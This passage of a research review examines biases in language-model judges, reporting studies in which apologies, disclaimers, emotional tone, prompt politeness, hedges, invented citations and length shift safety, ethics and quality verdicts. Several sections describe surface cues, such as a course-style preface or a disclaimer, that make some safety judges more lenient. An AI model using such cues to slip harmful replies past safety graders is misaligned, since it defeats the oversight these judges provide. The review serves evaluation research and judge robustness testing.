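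Part of the objection still stands, because the added sentence combines regret with refusal. The 97% therefore doesn't measure how much politeness alone sways GPT-4 Turbo, and the refusal might account for nearly all of it. Separating the two effects would require one version with only the regret and another with only the refusal, plus human judgments of both. The human labels that Eiras and colleagues collected can't be used to separate them, because the altered replies in that study had a new format or genre, not an added refusal.

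### Disclaimers and other commentary that adds no claim

The tone-only passages that Zhou and colleagues tested, such as disclaimers and moral reflections, give a partial answer because they contain no refusal. Their effect on the two most sensitive judges was about 2%, four or five times those judges' noise floors. For the other judges, the passages changed at most 0.6% of correct verdicts, too little to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency. The researchers call the results for individual passages suggestive, and they tested small and mid-sized judges rather than the strongest available.

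Moral commentary can also make a judge stricter. Adding a closing moral comment changed one safety classifier's ratings of 16 harmful replies from safe to unsafe and none from unsafe to safe, perhaps because the comment draws attention to the danger of the material.

An average of 2% may still matter if the judge is screening very many replies, or if one model adds disclaimers far more often than another. But for most comparisons between models, it is a small source of error next to the choice of judge.

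### Newer judges and newer refusals

One study found net win rates of 76% to 97% for the GPT-4 family, and another, two years later, found flip rates of around 2% or less. Most of this difference must come from the tests rather than from progress in the models, because GPT-4o mini appears in both studies. It had a net win rate of 76% for the apology in the first and changed 2.1% of its correct verdicts in response to commentary in the second.

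Several differences in design push the newer figures down. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked judges to choose between nearly identical texts, where a slight preference can decide the winner. Zhou and colleagues asked judges to label one reply at a time as safe or unsafe, and a slight preference changes that label only if the reply is close to the boundary. Few of the replies were close, because they came from successful attacks and the judges labelled more than nine in ten of them unsafe. Zhou and colleagues also told the judge in their general grading prompt to assess content and not tone, while the Cohere prompt did not define safety. Another difference is that the commentary did not contain a refusal.

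To measure progress fairly, researchers would need to give current judges the 2024 pairs with the same prompt and apology. Without that test, the evidence shows that some newer judges resist some kinds of commentary, but not how GPT-4 Turbo's successors would treat an apology in a paired comparison.

Better instructions may not solve the problem either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, which shares an author with the Cohere experiment. The judges could use an explanation of unfamiliar slang to reach better verdicts, but when the researchers changed the definition of safety, the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. The researchers varied which topics and degrees of severity counted as unsafe, not whether apologies counted, but the result is a reason to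 test whether a judge told to ignore disclaimers does so.

Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models, 70% of refusals gave an ethical reason, and 39% supplied a safer alternative rather than just offering to provide one.

Apologies no longer accompany most refusals in recent text, which could weaken the bias toward apologies in judges trained mostly on that text. These judges could also come to prefer whatever has replaced the apology, such as a moral objection to the request. A team testing a judge today should therefore look at how current models refuse before choosing its cues, and not rely on an apology alone.

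A judge that still favours apologies is now likely to favour older models over newer ones. It could also distort comparisons within one model family, because in the same study Qwen3-8B apologised in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%.

### Wording and separate safety criteria

Harm is often less obvious than in a reply about weapons or abuse, and the wording of an answer can then affect the verdict more. Vishnubhotla and colleagues studied 300 answers about matters such as creditworthiness, hiring and visas. They produced ten rewrites of each answer and put their six yes-or-no questions to six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

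They report how often a judge gave the same verdict on different versions of an answer, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for matches expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect consistency and 0 means no better than chance. Command A's safety verdicts matched 98.4% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.08 because it rated almost everything safe. A judge that labelled a random 1% of texts unsafe would also give matching verdicts about 98% of the time.

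Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest alpha for safety, at 0.65, but its verdicts still differed in about 15% of comparisons between versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts differed in about 22%. The models were generally more consistent in judging whether an answer was a refusal, with alphas from 0.63 to 0.82, probably because a refusal is usually explicit in the text, while the safety of financial advice depends on what might happen to someone who follows it.

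Some of this inconsistency is reasonable, since some of the rewrites arguably changed the advice, and a one- or two-sentence version may leave out an explanation or a warning. The judges also ran at their default settings, where some verdicts vary at random, and the published figures combine all ten kinds of rewrite. The figures therefore show that rewording and chance together can change a safety verdict, but they don't show which feature of style was responsible.

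The judges disagreed with each other even more. On the English answers in this category, they agreed about safety no more than chance would predict (an alpha of −0.04), compared with an alpha of 0.60 for answers about violence and other overt harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Command A applied an unusual standard for what counted as enough warnings and matched the other judges on that question only 59% of the time.

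Missing disclaimers also led to inconsistent ratings. In one case, a model predicted a woman's credit score from her financial details in a single sentence, with no caveat. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the English answer safe but rated the Hindi translation unsafe, because the prediction came without an explanation or disclaimer. A human annotator agreed with the unsafe rating. In the sample the researchers read, the judge was generally better at recognising appropriate content than at noticing when something was missing.

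## Politeness, warmth and emotional tone in ethical ratings

Tone can influence a judge in three ways. The reply it grades may be warm or rude, a person in the situation it assesses may be angry or sorry, and its own instructions may be polite or curt. A judge may be right to mark down an angry reply or to take account of a narrator's remorse, but it is much harder to see why the politeness of its instructions should change its verdict on harm.

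### The emotional tone of an answer

The most thorough recent test concerns answers to maths and science questions, not ethics. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports bias tests on seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models. A typed decision model is usually a language model fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text. The tests come from CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a 2025 benchmark covering twelve biases, nine of which suited this study. In each test, a judge compares two answers, one better than the other, then compares them again after one feature has been changed, to show whether the verdict changes.

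CALM's sentiment test used GPT-4 Turbo to write two answers to each of 150 questions, one clearer than the other but both with the correct result. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote each answer in four tones (cheerful, sad, angry and fearful), under instructions to keep the content and length the same. One angry answer, about the price of two cars, begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" The judge compared an emotional version of one answer with the original version of the other.

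Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the judge's random changes:

excess = share of verdicts that change after the rewrite − share that change on repetition.

The excess for the five judges from 2026 ranged from 29 to 38 percentage points, compared with 30 for GPT-4o and 17 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer judges were no less sensitive. These figures average a large effect from emotion in the clearer answer and almost no effect from emotion in the less clear one. The table gives the percentage of verdicts in favour of the clearer answer.

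| Judge | Both answers plain | Clearer answer emotional | Less clear answer emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 71 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 99 | 38 | 99 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 18 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 42 | 98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 38 | 99 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 30 | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 27 | 99 |
| Typed decision models (median) | 99 | 42 | 100 |

Nearly all the judges penalised emotion. Adding emotion only to the worse answer would have made the same judges look robust, because penalising it would have led them to the right verdict. Even cheerfulness, the tone closest to warmth, counted against an answer. For the median 2026 judge, making the clearer answer cheerful changed 44% of verdicts, while making it angry changed 80%.

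These numbers probably overstate the effect of tone. The better answer was better only because it was clearer, and an emotional rewrite can easily make an answer less clear. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others changed almost none, which would make sense if some had also made the answer worse in ways other than tone. People would have to compare the same answers to settle this. The prompt also told judges to ignore length, order and names but did not mention tone, and a student who asks about car prices may reasonably prefer an answer without contempt.

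### Politeness when the question is harm

There seems to be no published experiment that varies only the politeness or warmth of a reply and measures the effect on a judge's ratings of harm or ethics. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's apology also contained a refusal, and Zhou and colleagues added disclaimers and moral comments rather than making the reply's wording warmer. Politeness could plausibly make judges overlook harm, but the evidence is indirect. The CALM results are a reason not to assume that judges reward every pleasant tone.

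Such an experiment would need to define harm carefully, because many definitions count rudeness as harm. A prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) describes a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion, a definition taken from Perspective, a tool for scoring online comments. The five-point toxicity scale in *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) lists impolite language as mild toxicity and gives the top score only to text with a "polite, factual, and professional tone".

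Such definitions are hard to apply to polite hostility. Suppose somebody writes, "With the greatest respect, families like yours would be happier in another neighbourhood." The comment contains no insult, so a judge that focuses on the wording of the five-point scale might give it a good score. A judge that follows the policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026) should catch it, because the policy covers seemingly neutral statements that marginalise a group and requires the judge to consider a statement's intent and likely effect.

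A fair test would use four versions of such a comment: hostile and polite, hostile and rude, harmless and polite, and harmless and rude. The rude hostile version may deserve a somewhat worse rating than the polite one, because it adds an insult to the exclusion. The judge is too sensitive to politeness if politeness improves its rating of the hostile comment much more than it improves the ratings given by people using the same definition.

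### Empathy in clinical safety ratings

A warm reply to someone in distress can contain dangerous advice, and some rubrics make this hard to see by combining warmth and safety in one score. Under the general rubric in *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues* (2025), a reply earns the top score for strong empathy, friendly language, practical advice and attention to risk. A low score could therefore mean that the reply was cold or that it missed a suicide risk. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) instead has judges and clinical experts rate safety and empathy separately.

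Scoring empathy separately doesn't guarantee that a judge can recognise good empathy. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each grade 3,000 chatbot messages from scripted mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Their rubric scores empathy from 0 to 5 but allows no more than 3 for a message that merely performs concern. The judges agreed least about empathy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24, compared with 0.77 for crisis handling. According to Keeman and Keeman, the judges tended to give high scores to warm but hollow messages.

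Gemini 2.5 Flash was also far more lenient about safety. It marked 9.7% of the relevant messages as failures of crisis handling, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 30.8%. On the messages that a psychologist also rated, Gemini's crisis-handling scores averaged 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's. It even rated a reply as exemplary in a self-harm conversation where the user had the means at hand.

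It is unclear whether warmth caused these mistakes. Nobody made a colder version of the same messages, and a judge that is lenient about everything would produce much the same pattern. The only human ratings came from one psychologist who had helped design the rubric. People also often disagree about empathy. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations with distressed or delusional users, agreement ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 for safety but only from 0.31 to 0.55 for aspects of empathy.

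*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, used a judge to compare three OpenAI models after users complained that GPT-4o's successors had lost its warmth. The judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on several criteria. The models' average empathy scores were almost identical, ranging from 8.73 to 8.83. But GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on detecting crises (9.20 versus 8.41) and lower on giving safe advice (9.28 versus 9.70).

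The judge therefore scored each model's qualities at least partly separately, rather than repeating one overall impression under several names. But the study can't show whether warmth inflates a safety score, because the measured empathy hardly differed between the models. Users may also have been right about GPT-4o, and the judge may have missed the difference. The study had no human ratings to check the judge against, and the first author's company runs the scoring platform.

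A more direct test could start with someone who asks whether to stop taking their medication. Researchers would write good and bad advice, each in a warm and a cold version, and ask the judge to rate only safety. The quality of the advice should account for most of the difference in scores. Some effect of tone would be defensible, because a cold reply may discourage a person from seeking help. Clinicians would therefore need to rate the four versions too.

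### Emotion in the situation

In other studies, the emotion belongs to a person in the story rather than to the reply. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 4,678 short accounts of disputed behaviour from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.1 added a positive emotion to one copy of each account and a negative emotion to another. For example, a narrator buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models then rated how acceptable the behaviour was on a scale from 1 to 7.

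Saim and Jiang used a second dataset of claims about what somebody deserves. The claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable. In one group, the narrator expects a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is their anniversary, or because the narrator cheated on him. The last two columns below show how often an added emotion reversed a model's ranking of the reasonable and unreasonable pairs.

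| Rater | Positive emotion: mean change in rating | Negative emotion: mean change in rating | Positive emotion: order reversed (%) | Negative emotion: order reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7 | 7 |
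| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3 | 4 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested | not tested |

Positive emotions usually made the models judge behaviour more acceptable. Negative emotions made five of the seven judge it less acceptable, and the judgments of the two smallest models changed most. The changes for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were small, so the headline result that emotion reverses up to 20% of judgments doesn't apply to the stronger models in the study.

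The prompt may have inflated even these effects. It presented the original and both emotional versions together, with instructions to consider how much the emotions changed the acceptability and to write a sentence comparing each emotional version with the original. These instructions may well lead a model to respond as if it should find a change. In ordinary use, a judge sees only one version and isn't told to consider the emotion.

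Emotion can also be morally relevant. One of the templates added it with the phrase "Out of [emotion]", which states a motive. Cutting off a teenager's internet access out of anger is a different act from doing it out of compassion, and a judge that treated the two alike would be ignoring a difference most people care about.

Although remorse is a negative emotion, the models often rated behaviour as more acceptable when the narrator expressed it, as did all four human annotators. A narrator's remorse is some evidence that they recognise a wrong and may not repeat it, but a chatbot's apology before a harmful answer is not comparable evidence.

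Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' systematic response to emotion. The human evidence is limited, since four people rated 100 situations and differed widely. Negative emotions lowered one person's average rating by 0.26 points and raised another's by 0.85. Still, this suggests that a fixed penalty for negative emotion imitates human judgment poorly.

### The narrator's point of view

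*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) tested older models on 2,939 longer dilemmas from the same forum. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether to blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or to ask for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash generated the altered versions of the dilemmas.

Surface edits, such as adding a remark about the weather or removing a background sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, while rewriting the narrator's point of view changed 24.3%. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original dilemma three times, each model's verdicts were inconsistent on 4% to 13% of dilemmas, so the researchers treat the effect of surface edits as little more than noise.

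That comparison makes the models look slightly more stable than they are. The noise figure counts a dilemma if any of the three runs differed, while the other figures compare one new verdict with the majority of those three. A single extra run would usually differ from the majority less often than the three runs differ among themselves. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after surface edits, while its three runs differed on only 3.9% of dilemmas, so the edits probably had a small real effect on its verdicts.

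The much larger figure for point of view is real, but its name is misleading because most of the effect appeared without a switch from first to third person. Rewriting the story in the third person, with "the main person" in place of "I", changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other type of rewrite kept the first person and still changed 21.3%.

Both rewrites removed the forum's slang and made the language more neutral. The researchers also changed the instructions and answer labels to match, so instead of choosing between "You're the Asshole" and "Not the Asshole", the model had to say who was at fault. These questions differ slightly, because somebody who refuses to lend a grieving friend a spare room may be within their rights and still be behaving like an asshole. To isolate the effect of point of view, researchers would have to change the pronouns but keep the slang, question and labels.

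Even when only the narrator changes, the difference might not be a surface cue. A person who describes their own quarrel has a reason to leave out the worst parts, so the same events deserve more trust when a neutral narrator describes them. If the judge has to decide what probably happened and who was to blame, it has a reason to treat the two accounts differently. If the judge is told that every stated fact is true, that reason mostly disappears, and a change of verdict looks much more like an error.

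The models' verdicts did seem to depend on how trustworthy the narrator appeared. Adding a line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming only the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. Statements of guilt, reports that friends disapproved and admissions of a bad habit also shifted blame towards the narrator. The result for guilt is compatible with the finding that remorse makes behaviour more acceptable, because "I feel like I messed up" is partly an admission about what happened, while "feeling remorse" mainly describes an attitude to it.

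An edit was roughly twice as likely to change a model's verdict on a dilemma where the model often contradicted itself as on one where it was nearly always consistent. Testing a judge only on clear-cut cases will therefore make it look more stable than it is on the disputes people most want help with.

### Politeness towards the judge

Changes to the instructions can alter a model's moral verdict even when the tone stays the same. Using unaltered dilemmas, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 22.5% of verdicts changed when they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, which a model receives before the conversation. When they asked for the explanation before the verdict, 22.8% changed.

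The best evidence about polite and rude instructions comes from a study of search results, not ethics. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) had eight judges score the relevance of passages to search queries from 0 to 3. They used 3,498 pairs that people had labelled. The scoring criteria stayed the same, but the surrounding request had five levels of politeness, from "Don't waste my time with explanations" to effusive gratitude. Each level had three wordings, to help separate the effect of politeness from that of a particular phrase.

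Most judges changed little when the tone of their instructions changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the clearest change, agreeing with the human labels slightly more under both rude and very deferential instructions. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.43 to about 0.48 in each case. Zhang and Li argue that the judge mainly changed how strict it was and did not get better at recognising relevant passages.

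Let Δ be the judge's average score under neutral instructions minus the average human score, and let D be the change in the judge's average score under another tone. The change in the distance between the two averages is

A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was lenient, with a Δ of 0.54. If a different tone lowered its average score by 0.10, the gap would shrink to 0.44, A would be −0.10, and agreement should rise. If the human labels had been more generous than the judge's, the same change would have reduced agreement. Across the seven judges in this analysis, agreement tended to rise when A was negative and fall when it was positive. The rank correlation was −0.68 even when the researchers calculated A and the change in agreement from different queries.

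The order of the search results changed less than the scores. A standard measure of ranking quality, which runs from 0 to 1, moved by at most 0.011 on average, although some passages swapped places. No one has shown that harm judges behave similarly, but if they do, a curt prompt could change how many replies they label unsafe while having little effect on which of two models looks safer.

The prompts also varied in more than tone. An instruction not to waste time on explanations is rude, but it also asks for a shorter response. One deferential wording reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, while two others that a classifier rated as equally polite did not reduce it. A team that tests only one polite prompt and one rude prompt could easily mistake the effect of a particular phrase for an effect of politeness.

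## Hedging, confident justification and appeals to authority

Confidence is partly a matter of tone, but it also indicates how far a reader should rely on a claim. "That wire is probably dead" and "that wire is dead" are different advice to an electrician, even if the wire turns out to be dead. A hedge can therefore carry information that a judge should use. It can also be an evasion, as when someone asks whether it is all right to read their daughter's diary and is told only that opinions differ.

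A citation helps a reader check a claim if the source exists and supports it, but an invented citation only makes the claim look researched. A language-model judge that can't look up sources often has to guess whether a cited source exists and supports the claim.

### When a hedge decides the verdict

Researchers can largely avoid the problem with hedges by using factual questions and giving the judge the right answer. If the judge is told that Australia's capital is Canberra, "I think it's Canberra" is as correct as "it's Canberra". Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, took this approach with 320 short questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They wrote every answer both directly and with hedges such as "I think" or "probably", in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), which made 5,120 items. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini.

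Hedging made almost no difference when the judge graded one answer at a time. It accepted 99.8% of the correct direct answers and 99.9% of the correct hedged ones. The results were very different when it had to pick the more correct of two answers or call a tie.

| Pair of answers | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
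| Hedged answer right, direct answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The direct form had a net win rate of 99.7% when both answers were right, but it made a wrong answer win in only 2 of 1,280 comparisons, so Datta and Baitalik describe confidence as a tie-breaker.

When both answers were wrong, the judge called a tie in 89% of pairs and usually chose the direct answer over the hedged one in the rest. One could argue that a direct answer is slightly more correct when both are right, because it commits the writer more fully to the truth. By the same reasoning, a hedge should help when both are wrong, because a wrong answer is less misleading if it expresses doubt. Datta and Baitalik suggest a simpler possibility, that a direct answer looks more like the short reference answer.

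Their pilot study had pointed to a larger problem, with the judge accepting 19 of 20 correct direct answers but only 12 of 20 correct hedged ones. Some of the hedged Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous, and the gap disappeared after the researchers rewrote the templates. Anyone who tests for a hedging penalty should therefore have fluent speakers read the hedged sentences first.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found a penalty for hedging even in single answers. On one set of correct answers, hedges cut GPT-4o's acceptance rate from 92.7% to 73.7% and Llama-3-8B's from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. Human raters were almost equally accurate on plain answers (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). These judges also had a reference answer, but some of the hedges were stronger than "probably", which may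 explain some of the difference between the studies. One began "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which sounds almost like declining to answer.

Lee and colleagues also tested expressions of certainty, such as "very confidently". Most of their judges rated these lower than plain wording but higher than hedges. The direct answers in Datta and Baitalik's benchmark were also plain statements, so its results show a preference for unhedged answers rather than for displays of confidence.

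Hedges matter more when a judge has to work out the right answer for itself. In another of Lee and colleagues' tests, the judge saw a right and a wrong answer without a reference answer. GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time when neither was hedged and 88.3% when only the right one was. For Llama-3-8B, a much weaker judge, the figure fell from 77.0% to 46.8%. Hedging can evidently override correctness when a judge doesn't know the answer, rather than only breaking ties as it does when the judge knows it.

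Hedging can also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Developers who use such a judge to choose between models would penalise the one whose answers express uncertainty.

More recent judges do fairly well even without a reference answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had a model rewrite wrong answers to include phrases like "it is an indisputable fact that" and right answers to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and two open-weight models did so about 93% of the time. The test may have been easier than it sounds, since the paper's example of a "hedged" answer contains no hedge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that more assertive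 wording had a moderate effect under a standard prompt, moving verdicts towards an answer by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

All these tests use questions or tasks with definite right answers. Ethical questions seldom come with a reference answer, and two reasonable arguments may be close in quality, so a surface cue that acts as a tie-breaker could decide more verdicts. The nearest evidence from harm ratings is Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study of reworded advice, but it doesn't report the effect of weaker or stronger endorsement separately.

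### Fake sources in harm ratings

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety experiment provides direct evidence about authority. They added a fake source to each answer by opening it with "According to Wikipedia and academic research" and ending it with a footnote to a website called Online Safety. They expected the cue to be associated with safety because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources.

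Most judges instead marked answers down when they included the source. Net win rates against the same answer without the source ranged from 2% for Llama 3 8B to −48% for Command R, with a median of −7%. When judges compared answers from different models, including the source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, and no judge showed a preference for the source.

For a few judges, the source hurt an answer more in contests between models than in comparisons of nearly identical texts. GPT-4o had a net win rate of −4% on nearly identical texts, but a win-rate shift of −7 points in contests between models. Apologies showed the opposite pattern, with very high net win rates and much smaller shifts. GPT-4o may have treated the two versions of an answer as the same text and called a tie, but penalised the source when the other answer was different. A team that tested only nearly identical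 texts would have underestimated the problem.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant leave open why adding a source lowered win rates. The judges may have been right about some of the answers, since tweets about chemtrails are more persuasive with academic backing, and therefore probably more harmful. This can't be the whole explanation, because misinformation made up only 6% of the pairs. Even if the source had changed the verdict on every one of them, win rates would have fallen by about 6 points, which is less than the drop for Command R or GPT-4o.

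### Invented citations in general ratings

Language models that judge general quality have often rewarded appeals to authority. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier studies in which such appeals raised scores even when the prompt warned against them.

Yin and colleagues found that invented research had a large effect on recent judges. They took 500 factual questions, added invented research to the wrong answers, and asked the judges to pick the correct one. One wrong answer claimed that "Sokolov et al." had documented that phones die if charged past 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51.0%, which is about chance. The questions were probably not too hard, because the same judges scored above 92% on the confidence test, which drew on the same collection of questions.

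The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives no scores for the unaltered answers. The rewriting also made some right answers sound casual or unsure. In one pair, the right answer about vaccines and autism ends "not totally sure though", while the other answer describes Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper, which was real but fraudulent. The question asked what link Wakefield's paper had confirmed, so a judge might have chosen the second answer for its relevance.

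Lukassen and colleagues ran their CALM tests in October 2026 and got the opposite result. They used 150 varied user questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and appended an invented book, web address or quotation to one answer in each pair. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that favoured the preferred answer.

| Judge | No citation | Citation on the rejected answer | Citation on the preferred answer |
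|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59 | 47 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 75 | 48 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 94 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 71 | 90 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74 | 87 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 88 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 89 | 30 |
| Typed decision models (median) | 66 | 81 | 41 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the citations, while all the others penalised them, GPT-6.1 Sol most strongly. As with emotional tone, a test that added citations only to the rejected answers would have hidden this penalty and made GPT-6.1 Sol look 94% accurate.

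Many of these pairs were probably close, since even the best judge chose the preferred answer only 74% of the time without citations. But a citation on the preferred answer also reversed 14% of the verdicts that typed decision models had given with more than 90% confidence, compared with about 3% for most other cues in the study.

### Why judges reward some authority and punish some

The newer judges may be better at spotting fabricated references. This would fit the change from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, since both were given the same citations. Some were easy to doubt, such as one that credited Nelson Mandela with saying in a 1994 interview that the last step of a process would be "The bird leaves its nest."

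But a judge can identify a fake citation without discounting it. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its mistaken verdicts in Yin and colleagues' study, it typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, yet still reported no bias in its choice. A proper test needs real citations as well as invented ones. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) introduces AuthorityBench, a benchmark that varies both whether a claim is true and whether its citation is real, which is the right design for separating the two effects.

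The question put to the judge probably matters too. Yin and colleagues asked only which answer was factually correct, and a study that supports a claim would be a good reason to believe it. Lukassen and colleagues asked for an overall comparison on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and other qualities. A made-up reference is a defect under those criteria even if everything else in the answer is true, so some of the penalty may be sound judgment.

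The studies also differed in how well their citations fitted the answers. Yin and colleagues wove a specific study into the disputed claim, whereas Lukassen and colleagues put theirs in brackets at the end, often on answers that didn't need one. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the same footnote to every answer, including those about child sexual abuse, where it must have looked out of place. Citations seem to help an answer more where readers expect them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) covers answers to research questions. In that study, more diverse citations raised an answer's win rate by about 5 to 7.5 percentage points with four judges that could not look up the sources.

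It may also matter who vouches for the answer. Writers can use citations to promote their own answers, while a label in the judge's prompt seems to come from whoever is running the evaluation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's, and both to those labelled as a language model's. GPT-4o showed this kind of preference without mentioning the label in its explanations.

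Even a judge that can check the facts may defer to a supposed expert. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune*, a judge had to decide whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived but still failed the agent after reading a false assessment attributed to an expert.

In harm ratings, an appeal to authority can also make material seem permissible. Zhou and colleagues found that a university-course preface made some judges more lenient, while Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that a fake source made most judges stricter. Teams that test a harm judge should treat these as separate cues, because the preface excuses the material while the source only supports the material's claims.

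No experiment has yet varied the question, the placement and the authenticity of the source together, so how much each contributes is unknown. For now, it would be unwise to assume that a judge generally favors or penalizes appeals to authority.

### Separating assurance from reasons in a moral argument

The same care is needed with confident moral arguments, because a writer who makes an argument sound more certain often changes what it claims. Here is an invented example in a hedged version:

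> I think Dana should probably tell her brother that their father has changed his will. Her brother is about to sell his flat because he expects to inherit the house, and he may struggle to buy another.

And here is a confident one:

> Dana must tell her brother that their father has changed his will. He is about to sell his flat because he expects to inherit the house, and he will never be able to buy another. Ethicists agree that silence here is indefensible.

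A checker can go through the differences one by one and ask what each adds.

| Change in the confident version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "I think" and "probably" are gone | Assurance, with no new fact or reason |
| "Should" becomes "must" | A stronger duty, which leaves less room for competing reasons such as a promise to the father |
| "May struggle" becomes "will never be able" | A claim of greater harm, which would be a stronger reason if it were true |
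| "Ethicists agree" | A claim about expert opinion, with no name or argument to check |

A judge that prefers the confident version might be responding to any of these, so the pair cannot isolate the effect of confidence. A better pair would keep "should" and "may struggle", leave out the ethicists, and change only "I think Dana should probably" to "Dana should undoubtedly". A plain version with neither phrase would also help, since Lee and colleagues found that judges can penalize both hedges and expressions of certainty.

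People should read the versions too, because a good answer sometimes expresses doubt. If Dana had promised her father to keep the will secret, "probably" might be the more accurate word, and a judge of moral reasoning would have reason to prefer it.

The checker can then add a real reason to the hedged version, such as the fact that the father has already told two cousins and doesn't mind who else knows. This removes an important objection to telling the brother. A judge asked which argument is better supported should now choose the hedged version over the one that says "undoubtedly" but lacks the extra reason. If it still chooses the confident version, it is giving confident wording more weight than a reason.

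## Length, formatting and genre

Adding a reason to a moral argument also makes it longer, so a judge that favors length might choose the better-supported argument without evaluating the reason. This concern dates back to at least 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred answers with a repeated list. But judges of harm don't seem to reward length, and judges of general quality now differ widely in how they treat it.

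### Length in harm ratings

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant told Command R to lengthen the answers in their safety experiment, including the harmless ones, without changing the meaning or adding information. With every judge, lengthening one model's answers either left its win rate for safety unchanged or lowered it by less than 2.5 points.

When eleven judges compared an answer with a longer version of it, seven preferred the shorter one on balance. The longer version had a net win rate of −25% with GPT-4 Turbo, −22% with Mistral 8x7b and −14% with GPT-4o. Only Llama 3 70B and Command R clearly favored the longer version, at 8% each, and Command R was judging its own wording.

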